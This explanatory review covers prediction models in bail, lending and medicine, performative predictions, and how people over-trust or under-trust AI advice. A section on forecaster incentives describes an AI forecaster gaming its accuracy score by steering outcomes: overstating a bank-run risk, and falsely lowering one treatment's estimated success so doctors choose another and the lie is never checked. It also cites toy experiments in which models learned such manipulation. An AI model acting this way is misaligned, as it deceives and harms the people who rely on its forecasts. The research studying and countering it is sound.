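A bank that rejects an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. A court learns whether released defendants commit new crimes, but not whether the defendants it detained would have done so. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* notes that this problem hides only the mistakes of being too harsh, which may push decision-makers towards harsher choices.

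Judges' decisions about whom to release distort the models trained on the results. Imagine 100 defendants whose files look identical. Judges release the 60 who come to court with an employer or relative to vouch for them and detain the other 40. Six of the released defendants, or 10%, commit a new crime. If 16 of the detained defendants would have done so had they been released, the risk for the whole group is 22%. A model trained on the released defendants will give everyone with such a file a 10% risk, and a test on the next year's released defendants will support that figure. If a court then released all 100, 22 would commit new crimes, not the ten the model predicted.

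If the judges had detained people for reasons unrelated to risk, the 10% figure would have been correct for everyone. The records alone can't show whether they did. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, which partly solves the problem. Researchers can start with the people whom lenient judges released, let a model choose which of them to jail until it reaches a strict judge's jailing rate, and compare the resulting crime rate with the strict judge's. This works only for defendants whom at least some judges release.

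### Predictions that change the outcome

A performative prediction changes the chance of the event it predicts, because people act on it. Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form in 2020, which Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) restate in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*. Write θ for the model's settings, *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases after people respond to its predictions, and ℓ for the loss on each case. The model's expected loss, or performative risk, is

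PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

In ordinary machine learning, θ affects only the predictions. Here it also affects the cases on which researchers test them.

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining the model. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which the predictions never stabilize. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients with a predicted risk of death above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the extra care and only 20% of them die. After retraining on those records, the model predicts 20%, the unit withdraws the extra care, and 90% die, so the next retrained version predicts 90% again.

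Retraining can also settle on a bad outcome. Góis and colleagues studied a game in which a group avoids disaster only if enough members contribute. Suppose a group of ten needs four contributors, and each member will contribute only if the forecast shows exactly three others contributing, because only then would their own contribution make a difference. A forecast that lists four contributors comes true. If the first forecast lists seven, nobody contributes. The retrained model then predicts no contributors and is right every time. Góis and colleagues proved that, in a group where everyone trusts the forecasts, retraining for accuracy leads to failure with high probability.

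*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* distinguishes predictions that change the event from those that change only how people measure it. A lender that labels someone a bad risk charges them more, which makes default more likely. Police who send extra patrols to a predicted crime hotspot will record more crime there, even if the amount of crime stays the same. In both cases the later data support the prediction, so people are less likely to check it for mistakes.

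### Harm that looks like accuracy

When a treatment is scarce or has serious side effects, hospitals sometimes reserve it for the patients with the best predicted outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its dying patients and wants to treat fewer of them. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

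To see what happens to the model's measured performance, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and a 70% chance of surviving six months, with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours and a 50% chance of surviving six months with treatment, but 30% without it.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
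| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

One patient in ten dies as a result of the new policy, yet the AUC has risen because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was a success. A calibration check would show that the model now overestimates survival for fast-growing tumours. If the centre then retrained the model, it would predict 30% survival for these patients, and the case for withholding treatment would look stronger.

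A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If doctors use it to identify the patients at highest risk of a heart attack and give them a good preventive drug, those patients' outcomes move closer to everyone else's. Withdrawing the model because of its lower AUC would then harm patients.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model is useless for choosing treatment if it is calibrated both before and after doctors use it to decide who gets treated. Calibration at both times means that the observed risk in each group stayed the same, so the model either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. The proofs assume that patients fall into two groups and that doctors previously treated everyone or no one. Real hospitals are more complicated, but the simulations produced harmful policies with a rising AUC even when treatment effects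 were not unusually strong.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a policy of denying treatment based on predicted survival could continue after the facts that justified it have changed. If a hospital denies ECMO, a form of life support that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%, their survival may get worse because they don't receive it. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital won't be able to learn this from its records, because none of them will have received it.

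### What a forecaster gains by moving the outcome

So far nothing in the model has aimed at changing the outcome. A forecaster that seeks the best possible accuracy score may have a reason to do so. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster honestly states *p*, the expected Brier loss is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The expected loss, *p*(1 − *p*), is 0.25 when the event's probability *p* is 50% and 0.09 when it is 90%. A forecaster that can move the probability from 50% to 90% therefore cuts its expected loss by almost two thirds. Moving it to 10% cuts the loss by the same amount, so the forecaster can improve its expected score by making the outcome more certain, whether or not that outcome is good.

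Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast, and a forecast of *p* makes the true probability

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% and 90% chance of a run are all accurate once readers have reacted. Their expected Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 94.6% and the expected loss falls to 0.054, the lowest that any forecast can achieve. This forecast scores best even though it overstates the risk and is the worst one for the bank.

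The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster with no influence on the event does best by stating its real belief. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule can reward inaccurate forecasts once the forecaster has influence, and that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. For events with two possible outcomes, they could design rules that make the error as small as desired, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit, but they proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, an accurate forecast may be a bad one, like the 90% forecast of a bank run.

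In Hudson's intensive care unit example, patients get extra care only if their predicted risk of death is above 70%. A prediction of exactly 70% scores best, with an expected loss of 0.13, but the patients don't get the extra care and 90% of them die. A prediction slightly above 70% would save most of them, but its expected loss would be about 0.41.

The unit could instead ask for two predictions, one with the extra care and one without, and choose the better option. But this gives the forecaster another opportunity to mislead. Suppose one treatment has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses the first and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first has only a 20% chance, the doctor chooses the second, the expected loss falls to about 0.19, and the lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries the first treatment.

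Hudson's remedy is to ask two forecasters and score each on its accuracy minus the other's. Steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment improves both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither gains from it. Hudson proved that this scoring rule lets the decision-maker identify the best action. In experiments in a toy environment, the rule also removed manipulative behaviour that models had already learned. The main proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other about a treatment, it can again gain by steering the doctor towards that treatment.

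Fitting an ordinary risk model to old records does not reward it for influencing patients or defendants. Hudson lists several ways that incentive could still arise, including economic competition and models that search for the prediction with the highest expected score. Hospitals could create competitive pressure without meaning to if they kept whichever product had the highest AUC after deployment. In the cancer example, that rule would favour the harmful model.

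### Should predictions about individuals decide at all?

Wang and colleagues think these problems are serious enough to treat "predictive optimization" as illegitimate by default, unless a system's developer can show how it avoids seven common flaws. They use the term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They compiled 47 applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail. In the version published in 2024, they argue that the practice fails "on its own terms" because the flaws undercut the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers advertise.

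The flaws include wrong targets, the gap between prediction and intervention, and differences between the people a tool is used on and the people in its data. The Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, but in some places that use it the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, so courts there detain too many people. Wang and colleagues also cite limits on how well people's lives can be predicted, and differences in performance between groups that technical adjustments cannot fully fix.

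The remaining flaws concern how people can respond. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, many of whom had no effective way to challenge the decision. Proper appeals take staff time, which reduces the savings that justified automation. People may also change their behavior in response to how they are scored. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by predicted years of life after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, so patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys.

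Many of these objections also apply to human decision-makers. A judge deciding on bail also has to predict what the defendant will do, learns only about the people who were released, and may be biased. The useful comparison is therefore between the model and the judge. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made that comparison, using the near-random assignment of cases to judges to deal with selective labels. In one simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

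Kleinberg and colleagues also anticipated the objection that judges care about more than the average crime rate. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities. If even half of the reduction in jailing were achievable, refusing to use the model would keep many people in jail without improving safety. A default against predictive systems also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those wronged by an algorithm.

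However, these gains are simulated, and no court had carried out the policy. They depend on judges following the ranking and on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released. The simulation also has trouble with performative effects. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting a higher bail can make reoffending more likely. A lower crime rate also cannot settle whether it is just to jail someone for a crime they have not committed.

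Bail is also an unusually favourable case for prediction. The decision already depends on a forecast, there are millions of cases, and judges who differ in leniency see similar defendants, which creates a natural experiment. An employer choosing among job applicants has a less clearly defined outcome to predict and usually has no such experiment. The bail study is therefore good evidence against a general ban on predictions about individuals, but it does little to support a hiring score that has never had a comparable test.

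### Testing the decision as well as the model

Both sides of this dispute ask for a clear account of how a prediction leads to a decision and what the decision is meant to achieve. This account is needed before anyone builds or buys the model. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) turns ideas about valid measurement from the social sciences into questions that an organisation can discuss and answer in writing. For the care-management programme, it would have been enough to ask whether two equally sick patients could have different costs, and then compare their scores.

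The next step is to test what happens to people when staff use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers choose at random which doctors or other caregivers can see the predictions and then compare the outcomes of all their patients. The trial measures the combined effect of the model, the threshold and the doctors' reactions. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is cheaper but less reliable, because a new drug or a change in staffing could explain the difference.

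A court cannot easily randomise who goes to jail, but it can introduce a score in some courtrooms before others. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see how many repay. Organisations also need to record what the model predicted and what staff did in each case. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that retraining should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which requires this record.

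Regulators would also have to ask for different evidence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that US and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focused on predictive performance. If a trial finds that fewer patients die when their doctors can see a model's predictions, a fall in the model's AUC after launch is no reason to withdraw it.

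## What do people do when a model gives them a prediction?

In some experiments, people follow a model's predictions and make mistakes they would not have made alone, while in others they ignore predictions that are better than their own judgement.

### Are people and models better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and people using the AI. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers.

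People using an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever scored higher alone, the people or the AI. For example, doctors who diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own might reach 76% with a model that would get 80% right by itself.

The relevant comparison depends on what the deployer is free to do. If the law requires a judge to make the decision, the court needs to know whether judges decide better with a score than without one, and the first result is encouraging. A bank that could approve small loans automatically also needs to know whether its loan officers, using the model, make worse decisions than the model would alone.

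When people were better than the AI at a task, combining the two beat either one alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People using the AI |
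|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the people and the AI made their errors independently, at least one of them would be right on 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Participants came close to that accuracy on the birds, but on the reviews they would have done better by always copying the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves over the AI. People who do little better than guessing can't tell, so many of their changes to the AI's answers replace right answers with wrong ones.

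The type of task mattered too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options, as most consequential decisions require, and gained 0.19 on open-ended tasks, such as producing text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

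In more than 95% of these systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final choice. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, too few to tell whether that works better. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. The most recent experiments also predate today's language models.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a later review covering medicine up to August 2026, found good evidence that AI helps doctors spot things in images. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support, so the extra detections were not accompanied by more missed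 cancers.

Evidence on harder diagnostic reasoning is less favourable. In one trial, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half could use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that doctors can check a highlighted spot on a scan by looking at it, but that checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. The trial did not test this explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may give better advice, but doctors would still have to decide when to accept it.

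### Radiologists who trust a model too much or too little

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, told 27 radiologists that a new AI system would help them read 50 mammograms, but the researchers had written the system's suggestions themselves. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

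Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right, but still only 46% when it was wrong.

The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it shows how closely the radiologists followed the advice, but not how much worse they did than they would have alone. Sánchez adds that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in real products and that no patient's care was at stake. People may respond this way to advice from any source. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

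A model can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that some readers took the lack of a prompt as evidence that there was no cancer.

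In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 180 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Seeing the history improved the radiologists' estimates. Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved the estimates when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

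The radiologists made two mistakes in combining the AI's probability with their own. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. The AI also gives 40%, based on the same shadow. Its prediction adds no new information, so the radiologist should stay at 40%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice would multiply the odds by six again, to 36 to 9, or 80%.

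The same person can therefore both underweight a prediction and double count evidence. A radiologist may be too slow to change an opinion when the AI's prediction differs from it, and become far too certain when the prediction matches it. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, giving each case either to a radiologist or to the AI is usually better than having a radiologist decide with the AI's help.

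### Do doctors lose skill by using AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI systems mark suspicious areas on the screen. According to a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, these systems add about eight percentage points to the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when doctors who regularly use such a system work without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI in late 2021, and the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date. Counting only examinations without AI, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced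 and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The detection rate still fell after adjustment for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not decline, and the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly.

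Researchers disagree about whether the AI caused the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warns that other factors may have influenced the results. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it cannot rule out a seasonal change or unrecorded differences between patients.

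Others accept the finding but dispute that it amounts to a loss of skill. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can rely on an AI to point out growths may give more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data do not show where the doctors' attention went. But an earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they used such a system, perhaps because they were waiting for it to prompt them.

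In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for better trials. They also argue that existing trials that compare the same doctors' examinations with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit if getting used to AI makes doctors do worse without it.

The Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after researchers took it away. The researchers counted how many of 5,013 examinations found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

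| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly worse after losing it. This is some evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill. For experienced doctors, the range of plausible results excludes a fall as large as the one in Poland, but not a smaller one.

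Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the effect could be a temporary loss of vigilance that disappears once the AI is gone. The studies also counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and in Poland the decline did not extend to advanced adenomas, so doctors who use AI may mainly become less attentive to small growths. Neither study followed doctors who had trained with AI from the start, and those doctors might never acquire the skill.

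### Judges and risk scores

Judges who receive risk scores often set them aside. In the early 2000s, Virginia began to give judges a score for people convicted of certain non-violent crimes, so that those least likely to reoffend could avoid prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the scores, giving shorter sentences to defendants with low scores and longer sentences to those with high scores. But the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

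Part of the reason was that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending and therefore get high scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust. A researcher who assumed that judges care only about reoffending would wrongly record this leniency as under-reliance.

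From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a defendant's risk score when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that racial disparities in bail grew after the change. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more often, so white defendants benefited more. Judges were also more likely to override it for black defendants with a moderate score than for similar white defendants with the same score. A court that checked only whether the score was fair would not have found these differences in how judges used it.

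In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers chose at random whether the judge in each case would see the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,891 first hearings and found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on how defendants behaved afterwards.

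*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the Dane County trial, found that showing judges the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions about cash bail. Following its recommendations automatically would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, and a judge who largely ignored the assessment may have been right to do so. By contrast, the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues described in the previous section found large gains for bail decisions. One possible reason for the difference is that they used machine learning on a much larger set of facts than the Public Safety Assessment, a short checklist, uses.

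In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared individual bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They used differences in leniency between judges to estimate what would have happened to jailed defendants if they had been released. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

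The successful judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked, such as what they learned in the courtroom. The others were more likely to overreact to striking events. Banning overrides would therefore improve the decisions of most of these judges but lose the contribution of the best ones. A court that wanted to keep only the good overrides would have to record and evaluate each judge's decisions, because it can't tell from the number of overrides which judges are right.

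### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is the reluctance to use even an accurate model. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) made it widely known by reporting five experiments. In several of them, participants predicted how well business students would do, then chose whether to bet on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Participants forgave human errors more readily than the model's.

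In *Algorithm Appreciation*, by contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported that people gave more weight to advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told the same advice came from other people. Experienced national-security professionals were an exception. They gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and their estimates were less accurate as a result.

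These findings are compatible because participants in the first set of experiments lost faith in a model after seeing it fail, while those in the second had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. Many people seem to begin with high expectations of a model and then judge it harshly when it makes mistakes.

*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* warns that doctors may also stop trusting a colonoscopy system if they see it make errors or if it raises too many alerts. In the Norwegian study, some doctors found the system's warning sound disturbing, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that aversion may be one reason experienced doctors gained nothing from it. If a system raises many false alarms, a doctor can reasonably ignore most alerts but may then dismiss one that matters.

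### Advice from language models

A risk score gives a doctor or judge a number to weigh, while a language model can provide the whole answer and an argument for it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean accepting such an answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the problem.

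In the first experiment, researchers gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. Two thirds could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong.

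Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the chatbot's correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so they were only slightly able to tell them apart. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

If the chatbot was right on half the puzzles, people with access to it still solved about 51% on average, slightly more than people without it. Assuming they responded the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have had to be wrong on almost two thirds of the puzzles before access lowered their scores. Their inability to spot its mistakes is more worrying, because in a bail court or a hospital, a person harmed by such a mistake does not benefit from the model being right about other people.

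Time pressure did not make people turn to the chatbot more often. In a second experiment with 485 people, half had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They opened the chat on 50% of the puzzles, compared with 54% for those without a limit. The time limit lowered accuracy both with and without the chatbot's help. Under time pressure, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when it was right, but 12% when it was wrong.

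The participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. If an employer lets staff decide how much to use a model, the people who use it most may therefore be the least likely to notice its errors.

### The effect of feedback and incentives

People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. Some participants had a language model that had always argued for the right answer, and others had one that had always argued for the wrong answer.

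When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time, so they had not learned to tell the models apart. Trust was high at the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, much as in the experiments on algorithm aversion. In the fourth experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

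This kind of feedback is scarce in many high-stakes decisions. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy whether a scan showed cancer, but judges and lenders get no such feedback on the people they detain or reject. When feedback does arrive, it may come months later, without any reminder of what the model predicted. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) also describes research in which people who had grown used to direct answers from an AI later missed even obvious errors.

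Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants in the third cognitive surrender experiment were far more likely to override a chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and given immediate feedback. The wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. Because the experiment introduced payment and feedback together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

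*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested payment without feedback. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it.

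In the second experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for help slightly less often, and 17% of their answers were correct. In the third experiment, reminders of the payments appeared before every question. People with access to the AI then declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without payments, but people without AI who faced the same payments declined 41% of the time.

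The participants had some reason to trust the AI. They did not know that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong, and newer models were right more often on most of these questions. The stakes were also tiny compared with those in a court or hospital. But the effect was just as strong in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, as a risk score often does in a patient's record. Doctors and judges can also say that they do not know enough, for example by ordering another test or adjourning a hearing, but they may not do so if a prediction makes them feel that they already know enough.

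## Which working procedures reduce over-reliance?

An organisation can change when its staff see a prediction, what they see with it, and which cases they review. Many of these changes make staff overrule the model more often, which can do harm as well as good.

### Good and bad overrides

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers check every case, catch 40% of the model's errors and wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs. They correct 20 errors but add about 48 new ones (5% of 950), so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to about 78. Counting only the 20 corrections would make the review look effective.

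The same reviewers would be useful with a worse model. If it got 200 cases wrong, they would correct 80 errors and add 40. They correct as many errors as they add when the model is wrong in about 11% of cases. When it is wrong in only 5%, they help only if they wrongly override fewer than about 2% of its correct outputs. A review that helped when a hospital bought its first model may therefore become harmful as the model improves, even if the reviewers perform as well as before.

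This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 20 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 48 new ones were unnecessary follow-up appointments, the review could still be worthwhile. The organisation needs to know both numbers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures "corrective" overrides of wrong advice separately from "detrimental" overrides of correct advice.

### Deciding before seeing the prediction

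A hospital can ask doctors to write down their own judgement before they see the model's output, then let them revise it. This is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts quick, intuitive decisions to make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

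*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three forcing methods on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The three methods did about equally well, so the results below combine them.

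| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of the gain on the questions it got wrong. Both groups did worse than the AI would have done alone.

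This experiment gives mixed evidence that users dislike cognitive forcing, although people often cite it for that claim. Participants rated the cognitive forcing versions as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the versions they liked and trusted least. But they were only slightly less willing on average to use the cognitive forcing versions (3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78), and the difference could be due to chance. People who said they enjoy demanding mental work showed a clearer dislike but also benefited more. Their rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%, while the fall among the others, from 50% to 37%, was not statistically significant.

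Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they were particularly ineffective for people who do not enjoy demanding thought. A deployer can't assume that a method that worked for pictures of food will work in a clinic.

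Deciding first may also make people cling to their first answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but it suggests that a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may gain little from seeing a correct prediction afterwards.

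The main drawback is the extra time, because staff have to work through every case without help before they can use the model. But this also gives the organisation a record of their initial judgements, which it needs in order to measure how much they rely on the model.

### Explanations

A model can also explain its outputs so that reviewers can reject those based on bad reasons, but people often treat the presence of an explanation as a reason to agree. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, and did not improve the combined performance of people and AI.

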